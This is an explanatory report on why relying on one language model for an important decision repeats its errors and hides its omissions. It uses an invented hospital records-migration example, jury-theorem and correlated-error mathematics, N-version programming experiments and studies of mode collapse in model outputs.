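# Relying on one language model for an important decision: why its errors repeat and what it can miss

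## What does it mean to depend on one language model for a decision?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People making important decisions often use the same model to suggest the options, list the risks and check the finished plan. In this report, "single-model dependence" refers to that practice. Because all three replies come from the same source, a mistake in the first tends to recur in the other two, even though they look like separate steps of careful work.

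An invented case makes this easier to follow. A hospital must decide whether to move all its patient records to a new supplier's system in one weekend. Its manager asks one model for the options, then for the risks, then writes a plan and pastes it back in for review. Suppose that an independent auditor would list ten risks:

1. records that the transfer corrupts
2. records that never arrive
3. records that end up attached to the wrong patient
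4. a broken link to the laboratory
5. a broken link to radiology
6. new daily routines that staff have not practised
7. no senior doctor in charge of the move
8. a long dip in efficiency afterwards
9. no way back to the old system if the move fails on Sunday
10. no paper procedure for patients who arrive that weekend

The first eight risks are based on what happens in real clinics and hospitals, while the last two are invented. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, links changes of supplier to corrupted data, missing data and mismatched patient records. Bates and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, call such changes remarkably complicated, partly because of the many connections to areas such as the laboratory and radiology. *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* reports that the move changed the entire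 workflow at one Ontario practice and needed physicians to lead it. Sittig, Yackel and Singh (2023), in *Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, write that organisations often do worse on some measures of cost, quality and efficiency for up to two years.

Now suppose that the model's reply contains seven of the ten. Missing are the records attached to the wrong patient, the way back and the paper procedure. The manager builds her plan around the seven. The review comes back with two sensible remarks about staff training and nothing about the other three. She has asked three times, and the plan looks checked. (The seven and the three are made up as well, and measure nothing.)

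### How a model is made

All of her replies come from one set of numbers. A language model is a network of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers set the weights. It also notes that the public knows rather little about how most advanced models are developed, so the figures below come from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions anyone can inspect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. The models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, but they go through the same broad stages.

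In pre-training, the first stage, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. Olmo 3 trained this way on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that the team had picked for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on long documents. This took about 47 of the larger model's 56 days of training. Most of what the weights contain about hospitals comes from this stage. If people have written a great deal about training staff on a new records system and very little about mismatched patients, the weights will reflect that imbalance in every conversation. Anything that happened after the developer collected the text is absent unless the user or a search tool supplies it.

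This stage produces the base model, which only continues text. Given a request for ten risks, it may well continue with another request. So the developer next trains it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers was trained on about 2.3 million examples, all of which came from two other language models (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). The examples determine the layout and tone of a finished answer, and presumably also where a list of risks stops.

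The next stage, preference tuning, trains the model to give answers that human raters or a reward model score highly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains the best-known method. People rank several answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers with high predicted scores. A more direct method, used for Olmo 3 with some 200,000 pairs or more, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Preference tuning determines which of several acceptable answers the manager will usually get, and it tends to narrow their range. If the raters liked tidy, confident plans, she will get them regardless of who she is or what her hospital is like.

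The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This makes the model better at working through problems with a definite answer. Ettinger and colleagues extended the method to general chat too, but nobody has a list of correct answers for the risks one hospital faces over a weekend, so the manager benefits from this stage only indirectly.

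A model's training path is everything that shaped it, from the first text to the last round of tuning, and all of it is over before she types a word. Her questions change the reply but not the weights, and a new chat starts from the same weights. Developers update their models from time to time and build products around them that can search the web or filter the output. The product she uses may therefore behave differently next year, but that is little help with a plan she must finish by Friday.

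### Why two replies differ

The manager will still get a different text if she asks the same thing twice, because there is an element of chance in how a model writes. At each step the weights produce a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x and t is the temperature, the software draws from

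q(x) = p(x)^(1/t) / Σ p(y)^(1/t),

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens y. At t = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the likely tokens become likelier still, until at 0 the same top choice wins every time. Above 1 the odds even out.

Suppose that after the words "the biggest danger is", a model assigns a probability of 90% to "downtime", 9.9% to "training" and 0.1% to "misidentification" (treating each as a single token). At temperature 2, these become about 73%, 24% and 2.4%. At temperature 0.5, "misidentification" drops to about one chance in 800,000. The three words stay in the same order of likelihood at any temperature. A higher temperature makes the rare word more likely, but it does the same for every other unlikely word in the reply, including the wrong ones.

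How much a higher temperature helps in practice is less clear than the formula suggests. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that higher temperatures reliably made answers more varied in meaning, but the gain was much smaller when the prompt used the full template that chat products wrap around a user's words. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied longer exchanges among models and found no such steady rise. Within a run, middling temperatures generally gave the widest range of content, and the highest setting gave less. Both results can be true because the set-ups are so different. Neither result gives the manager much reason to expect that changing the temperature would reveal her three missing risks.

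If the manager asks the model again, she will mostly see new wording. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of many prompts from Olmo 3 and compared them in vocabulary and in meaning. On their measure of distance in meaning, the base model's answers were 0.32 apart on average, and those of the two fully tuned versions were 0.12 and 0.11 apart. The estimated number of really different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, and on a set of school mathematics problems to 1.3. The variety of vocabulary held steady or rose. On story prompts it more than tripled for the version that reasons first, while the distance in meaning fell by more than half. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. The figures also come from a small model at a fairly low temperature, 0.6. Still, two replies can give the manager the same advice in almost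 entirely different words, and she has no easy way to notice that.

### Errors that change and errors that stay

Suppose she asks for the risks in five fresh chats. The broken link to radiology appears in three of the five lists. Leaving it out is a random error, which changes between calls, so asking again will probably fix it. Records attached to the wrong patient appear in none of the lists. Leaving them out every time is a systematic error. It comes from the model's weights or from something in her question that stays the same, so asking again reproduces it. From here on, a blind spot means a fact, option or risk that a model leaves out or gets wrong nearly every time someone asks.

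Karouzos and colleagues have an example of each. On the school mathematics problems the base model was right a little over half the time, and its mistakes were scattered. Taking the most frequent of its 16 answers raised its score by 24%, since the scattered mistakes lost the vote. They then did the same on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written around popular misconceptions. There the most frequent answer was right *less* often than a single answer, for every model they tried. The models had settled on the misconception, and the vote confirmed it. (Repeated answers from one source count for less than they seem to even in milder cases.)

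In practice, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. If a risk appears in one reply out of twenty, chance determines whether a given reply includes it, but a manager who asks three times will probably miss it, just as if the model never produced it.

### Errors with no sentence to doubt

Omissions in a model's reply are harder to notice than false statements. If the reply wrongly says that "the laboratory link reconnects automatically", the manager can call someone to check, but if it never mentions patients who arrive on Saturday night, nothing in the reply will prompt her to ask about them. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) describes the same problem with privacy policies, where a model may leave out how long a company keeps data or whom it shares them with. Users can easily overlook such gaps because the answer covers what they asked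 about and looks complete.

Software that checks text has the same difficulty noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took notes of medical consultations, removed one fact from some and added or altered one in others, and had language models compare each note with the transcript. They measured how often the damaged note scored below the intact version, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight checker designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for additions and alterations, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Having the checker first list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with something missing. These checkers had a transcript to compare the note with, whereas the manager has no document that sets out what her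 list of risks should contain.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance with lists, where models detected planted wrong entries six to seven times more often than planted omissions. The models were also much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. In most of the tests, the models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap between judging and listing when a simple rule defined the set. No simple rule generates the risks of moving a hospital's records. So if the manager asked whether records might end up attached to the wrong patient, she could well get an excellent answer, but she would have to think of the question herself.

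### A human adviser is one source too

One objection is that hospitals have always relied on single sources. If the manager had hired a consultant instead, the consultant would also have had one education, a handful of past projects and a plan of his own to defend, and he might have overlooked Saturday night just as easily.

People do leave things out, and often the same things as one another. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 notes drafted by a model, which found six omissions and one invention. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the patients with the omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked the same item. The researchers took this to mean that the items mattered little, which may be right, but it also means that a second doctor would often not have caught the gap. The invention was a splint and a dressing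 that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted it. However, Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

Without the model, the manager may have only her own list of four risks rather than a better adviser. In that case, a model that adds three more risks helps her. For a single use, one consultant could be better or worse than one model.

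If a consultant writes the plan, the hospital can ask someone with different professional experience to review it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that this is why people send three engineers to check a bridge or put two pilots in a cockpit, and that the reasoning fails when the extra reviewers all run on the same model under different labels. Two partners from the same consulting firm are open to some of the same doubt. If a model writes the plan, someone in a hurry will ask the same model to review it in a new browser tab, because this is free and takes seconds, but the reviewer then has the same training as the writer.

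Other people involved in the decision may be using the same model. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, an opinion essay with no measurements, argues that when users carry text from one AI system to another, they also carry over its framing and assumptions, then mistake the result for independent confirmation. In the hospital's case, the new supplier's project lead could draft the schedule with the same model the manager used, the insurer could have it summarise what might go wrong, and a board member could paste the plan into a fresh chat to check it. If none of the four documents mentions records attached to the wrong patient, each person might take the other three as a reason to stop looking. Four human advisers might all miss that risk too, but they would have to miss it separately or have trained in the same place. When one model is behind all four documents, a single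 gap in its training can explain all four omissions.

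## Why do several answers from one source count for less than they seem to?

Most people find agreement reassuring, and the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 explains why it often should reassure them. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the theorem's conditions. An odd number of voters each choose between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance p of being right, and p is above one half. They also vote independently, so once the right option is fixed, one person's vote gives no clue to anyone else's. Under these conditions, a bigger jury is always more likely to reach the right majority, and its chance of doing so approaches 100% as it grows. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 95% with fifteen.

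Several answers from a single model do not meet the condition of independence. Karge describes a simple way to represent this dependence, which voting theorists call the opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgement. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π².

If p is again 0.7 and the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she ignores him and then judges correctly, which has probability 0.7 × (1 − π). This falls below one half once π passes 2/7, or about 0.29. Above that value, a large jury is wrong whenever the leader is, so its majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. This requires a correlation of only 0.08. When all the answers come from one model, its weights play the leader's role, because every reply depends on them.

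The theorem still holds with some correlation between votes. According to Karge, Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, allows votes to be correlated but limits their average correlation. A hospital manager with three replies can't check whether they meet such a limit, because she would need a record of which replies were right over many similar questions.

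### The effective number of votes

A short calculation shows how much correlation costs. Suppose that k answers each contain an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of n independent answers would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the k correlated ones:

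n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys in which people from the same cluster give similar answers. If ρ is 0.2, five answers are worth 2.8 votes, ten are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. The total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten language-model judges are worth about 3.5 effective votes.

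The formula gives the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority. In the opinion leader example, two juries with similar ceilings on effective votes can differ greatly in accuracy. At π = 0.28, the correlation is 0.078 and the ceiling is about 12.8 effective votes. At π = 0.30, the correlation is 0.09 and the ceiling is about 11.1. As the juries grow, the first one's accuracy approaches 100% while the second's stays at 70%, because the threshold of 2/7 (about 0.286) lies between the two values of π.

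Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation makes a jury less reliable in one setting, and that correlation has no effect on reliability in another family of probability distributions. In the first setting, enlarging the jury can also make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size. The individual voters' accuracy matters too. On one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, a panel of three leading models had 1.4 effective votes and a mixed panel of eleven had 3.8, yet the majority of the three was right more often, at 93.3% against 91.5%, because those models were individually more accurate.

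### Five lists of risks

The manager's list of risks is a slightly different problem because she doesn't need a majority. A risk only has to appear in one of five lists for her to have it, so what matters is how many risks appear in none of them.

Suppose the model names seven of the auditor's ten risks per call on average. In the best case, each risk has a 0.7 chance of appearing in each call, independently of the other calls. The probability that five calls all miss a given risk is then 0.3⁵, so together they miss about 0.02 risks on average. In the worst case, the model names the same seven risks every time, so the other three are still missing after five calls or even fifty.

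Between these extremes, some risks come up nearly every time and others seldom. A Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe how the chances vary. It has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two calls over the same set of risks is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4 give a = 1.05 and b = 0.45. With these values, a little over a third of risks have more than a 90% chance of appearing in any one call, and about 4% have less than a 10% chance. The probability that all five calls miss a risk is

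(0.45/1.5) × (1.45/2.5) × (2.45/3.5) × (3.45/4.5) × (4.45/5.5) = 0.076,

so five calls miss about 0.76 of the ten risks on average. Each fraction is the chance that one more call misses a risk that every earlier call has missed. The first is 30% and the fifth is 81%. A risk that has failed to appear four times is probably one that the model rarely produces, so another call has little chance of finding it.

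| Calls | Missed if every risk has a 0.7 chance | Missed if chances vary (ρ = 0.4) | Missed if three risks never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 3 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.38 | 3 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 0.19 | 3 |

The first row is the same in all three cases, so the manager cannot tell from one list which case she is in. She can learn a little more by comparing two lists, which would share an average of 4.9 of the auditor's risks in the first case, 5.7 in the second and seven in the third. A large overlap suggests that further calls will add little, but it does not show whether anything is missing, or what.

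Suppose she instead asks the model a yes-or-no question five times and takes the majority answer. Suppose also that the model is right 70% of the time across such questions, and that its chance of being right varies from question to question according to the same Beta distribution. The majority would be right 84% of the time if the answers were independent. Because they aren't, it is right 73% of the time, and asking more times would not raise that above about 75%.

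Unanimous agreement is also much weaker evidence when answers are correlated. If five independent answers with this accuracy all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time, compared with only about 85% in the correlated case. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make the general point in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. They also cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent.

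Sasahara and colleagues also calculate how much disagreement to expect from a good panel. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, there will be at least two on each side on about 61% of questions, although the majority will almost never be wrong. A panel that hardly ever splits this way may have been given easy questions, but if the questions were hard, the lack of dissent is a reason to suspect that its members are repeating one another's errors.

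### Why separate work still fails together

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that the expense of writing everything several times held it back. People are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

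The hope was that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally do not, even if they never communicate. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a given task, and let θ be the share of them that fail on a particular input. Difficult inputs have a high θ and easy ones a low θ. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that they fail together is

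E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If each condition is equally likely, either coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because the same condition affects both coins even though neither influences the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* concludes that the more the difficulty varies, the less reliable the combined system is compared with one whose parts fail independently.

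The same rule applies to the hospital's lists. When the chance of missing a risk varies, the probability that two calls both miss a risk is 0.3² plus the variance of 0.084, or 0.174. This gives the 1.7 missed risks in the table.

When failures are rare, even a small correlation between them matters a great deal. Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on θ, so they worked through distributions that seemed plausible. In one of these, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. The correlation between two programs' failures is only about 0.03, yet the two fail together roughly 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An engineer who assumed independence would order five versions to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would actually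 need seventeen.

Adding versions can also make a vote less accurate. Suppose that 60% of all possible programs fail on each of a few inputs. A larger vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs, because most of the possible programs are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting lowered accuracy on popular misconceptions, which fits this pattern.

Across many questions, one model's repeated answers tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder for the model than others. The formula's variance term accounts for this correlation. Bertalanič and Fortuna write that independent samples have zero correlation by construction, which is true for any single question, since each reply is a separate draw from the same probabilities. In their own measurements on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model had an agreement of about 0.97 before exchanging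 any messages, on a scale where 1 means full consensus.

### The test with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, each write a program from the same specification. The program was for a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and checked the results against those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

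Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers does not explain them. One of the most experienced participants, who had written software for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

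Some of these mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions.

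The result provoked a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students said that Knight and Leveson's programs came from a small classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

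Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when several programs fail on the same input, and faults in quite different parts of two programs can cause that. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for such shared failures. They also noted that their students' programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that had published failure rates.

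The reply is one side's account, though it quotes the critics at length. Its strongest evidence is a separate NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that study also rejected independence, and one of their critics was on its team. The objection about scale is stronger. The programs in the original experiment were a few hundred lines long and all solved one problem, and the original paper says the result may not extend to others.

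Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, and the average vote among three failed on 0.004%. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, whereas with independent failures the factor would have been some 600. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), concludes that independence cannot be assumed, but that separately written versions can still be expected to improve reliability by some amount that is hard to measure.

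The rarer failures are, the harder it is to measure whether separately developed versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Among aircraft makers, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

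Littlewood and colleagues also point out that running several identical copies of a program gives no guarantee against design faults, because every copy contains them. A language model's replies vary more than identical copies do. But the 27 students' errors coincided ten times as often as independent errors would have, although the students had different educations and textbooks and so presumably had less in common than three replies from one model.

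### Two ways to be wrong together

Knight and Leveson and their critics disagreed partly about what counts as a shared failure. One critic held that a vote goes wrong only if the versions produce *similar* wrong outputs, since otherwise their disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no usable output has failed too. They are right about a flight-control system with nothing to fall back on, but a manager with time to make a phone call can check when answers disagree, so the difference between disagreement and a shared wrong answer matters a lot.

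Eckhardt and Lee had already described both possibilities. When an input is hard for two programs and both fail on it, they can produce different incorrect outputs or the same one.

Suppose the hospital's transfer will take 40 hours, and the manager asks five times how long to allow. If the replies are 12, 20, 25, 60 and 75 hours, all five are wrong, but they differ so much that the manager would probably ask the supplier before planning around them. Five replies of 24 hours would also be wrong, but their agreement would look like confirmation. Both sets count as five errors out of five, so an error correlation computed only from right-or-wrong records cannot distinguish them.

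Bertalanič and Fortuna separately measure how varied a group of replies is and whether the replies are right and wrong on the same problems. On mathematics problems where a model can write any number, wrong answers are spread over many values, so the replies can look varied even when they are right and wrong on the same problems. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so the two measures give similar results.

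The kind of fault in each program does not determine whether the programs fail on the same cases. Four of the 27 students made the same error in comparing angles, and it made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Many of the faults that did cause joint failures looked unrelated to one another.

Wrong answers about a number of hours can differ from each other, and the disagreement shows that at least some of them are wrong. But if five lists of risks all leave out the same one, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

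### Many decisions at once

Correlation has another effect when many decisions, rather than one, depend on the same source. Imagine 100 hospitals that each rely on a model for a plan, and each plan has a 5% chance of failing badly. On average five plans fail, whether or not the failures are related, but related failures can push the number in a particular year further from that average.

If the failures are independent, the number of failures has a variance of 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 and a standard deviation of 2.2. If each pair has a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times as large, and the standard deviation is 9.9. If the chance of failure varies from year to year according to a Beta distribution with that mean and correlation, about half of all years have no failures, and in about 8% of years twenty or more hospitals fail. With independent failures, twenty or more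 hospitals would fail in about one year in ten million.

The years without failures are misleading. A regulator who looked at three of them in a row might conclude that the plans were excellent, and each hospital would be right that its own risk was only 5%. The extra danger is that the failures happen together, when neighbouring hospitals cannot take one another's patients and the supplier has twenty emergencies to handle at once.

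In this calculation the average number of failures stays at five. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make the average outcome worse as well. In its model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, so each firm does better by choosing it, whatever the other firm does. But if both choose it, the second firm works from the same flawed list as the first and takes the next name. If the firms used separate evaluators, the second firm's list would contain different mistakes and might rank highly a good candidate whom the first firm had missed.

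At some levels of accuracy, two firms that share a hiring algorithm together end up with worse employees than if both had kept their less accurate evaluators. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms are better off sharing it. This is a mathematical result about a simplified market, with no data from real employers.

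## Does one model repeat the same answers, and what does it leave out?

How much the hospital manager gains by asking one model five times depends on how much its replies vary. The calculations so far used an assumed amount of variation, but researchers have also measured it, usually by sending a model the same request many times and comparing the replies. They agree that models repeat themselves even when many different answers would be acceptable, but not on how much. They have measured this repetition far more often than what the replies leave out.

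### Fifty answers to the same request

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started from 37,426 short English requests that people had typed into a chatbot, taken from a collection called WildChat. A language model sorted the requests and classed about 26,000 as open-ended, meaning that they had no single right answer. More than half of these asked for creative writing. About 15% asked for brainstorming, the closest category to the manager's request for a list of risks.

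The team chose 100 of the open-ended requests and sent each one 50 times to every model. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. To compare the replies, they used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If two replies have the lists a and b, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

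sim(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

A value of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0. Averaging over the 1,225 pairs among fifty replies gives one figure for each model and request. That average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly chosen replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Jiang and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities when many are acceptable. To check whether many were acceptable, they had 25 people compare each of several hundred pairs of replies. The raters often disagreed about which reply was better, so the models were not just repeating the only good answer. Paraphrasing a request did not prevent repetition, since replies to the different versions still shared whole phrases.

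The sampling settings, which the team describes as very adventurous, still excluded unlikely tokens because one of them, top-p, was set to 0.9. At this setting, the software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 90%, and discards the rest. With the earlier probabilities for "downtime" (90%), "training" (9.9%) and "misidentification" (0.1%), the filter would keep only "downtime", so the other two words could not appear at that point in the reply.

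Jiang and colleagues also tried a method called min-p at a temperature of 2. They set it to discard any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In the example, this would now keep "training" but still discard "misidentification". With min-p, 61.2% of pairs of replies scored above 0.8. Such filters keep a lot of nonsense out of the text, but they can also remove unlikely ideas, so an idea missing from all fifty replies may still have some small probability in the model.

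### How similar are two different ideas?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 between replies to the same request should not be judged against the 0.1 between replies to different requests. Replies to different requests have almost nothing in common. For example, one pair consists of a blurb for an invented religious society and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatty tone, so they will score far above 0.1 even if their ideas are completely different.

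To see how far above, Schaeffer and colleagues examined replies from 43 models that Jiang's team shared. They looked for pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They used a grouping algorithm to sort the embeddings for 50 requests, and a language model to label the main idea in each of 100 replies to each of 15 requests. The last row of the table gives Jiang and colleagues' figures for replies to the same request, whatever their ideas.

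| Pairs of replies to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to the grouping algorithm | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to the language model | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, with min-p | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two replies contain the same idea. But pairs in the last row exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

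It is unclear how much more alike the models' answers are than people's, because neither team measured how similar fifty people's answers would be. Many people would presumably also compare time to a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers through crowdsourcing but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Their floor of 20% to 32% also comes from pairs that models wrote. Any format, tone and length that the models share could make those pairs more similar. Human answers with different ideas might score lower, and the real excess would then be larger than it looks.

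Schaeffer and colleagues replicated the measurement. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics, 50 times each. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. Most of these models were newer than the ones Jiang's team had used, so a year or so of development had not lowered the figure.

For the manager, an average of 0.8 has a further drawback, because two quite different situations can produce it. Suppose she asks fifty times for the single biggest danger of the move. In one case, every reply names downtime in slightly different words, and the pairs have an average similarity of 0.81. In another, forty replies name downtime and each of the other ten names a different danger. If pairs that name the same danger average 0.87 and pairs that name different ones average 0.70, the overall average is again 0.81, since about 64% of the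 pairs match. The first set of replies contains one danger and the second contains eleven. (All the figures in this example are invented, apart from the 0.70, which is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas.)

### One common idea and many rare ones

Counting the ideas directly is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify what time was compared to in each of their 750 metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. These percentages overlap because some replies offered several metaphors. In the replies from Jiang's team, a river appeared in 90.2% and the next most common comparison, a thief, in 4.5%.

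Jiang and colleagues had described the replies as forming two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In the recount, only 3.3% of the replies they had shared were about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that "two groups" is a poor description, but their correction hardly suggests that the models are more imaginative. Their stronger point is that the original paper's example, time, was unusually favourable to its argument. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced the least variety within a single model, so the 80% figure should not be taken as typical.

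Many of the rare ideas came from the 132 replies that offered a choice of metaphors, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those replies. All the replies together compared time to 37 things, 26 of which never appeared in a reply that gave only one metaphor. Of the 617 replies that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the variety with a count that gives less weight to rare ideas. If pᵢ is the share of idea i, the effective number of ideas is

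exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Five equally common ideas count as 5. If one idea has an 80% share and four have 5% each, they count as about 2.2. By this measure, the replies with a single metaphor contained 1.86 ideas, while all 750 replies together contained 6.23.

This suggests that the manager would learn more by asking once for a long list of risks than by asking several times for the biggest one. But the models that offered several metaphors did so unprompted, and they may also differ from the rest in other ways. The 750 replies also came from 15 models, so someone who uses only one may see fewer of the rare ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model produces the same ones.

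They also tested whether rewording the request would produce more variety, using five alternatives fixed in advance. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés. Another told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Every rewording made the replies more varied on most measures. The poet wording raised one measure of how many directions the replies spread in from 13.8 to 44.8.

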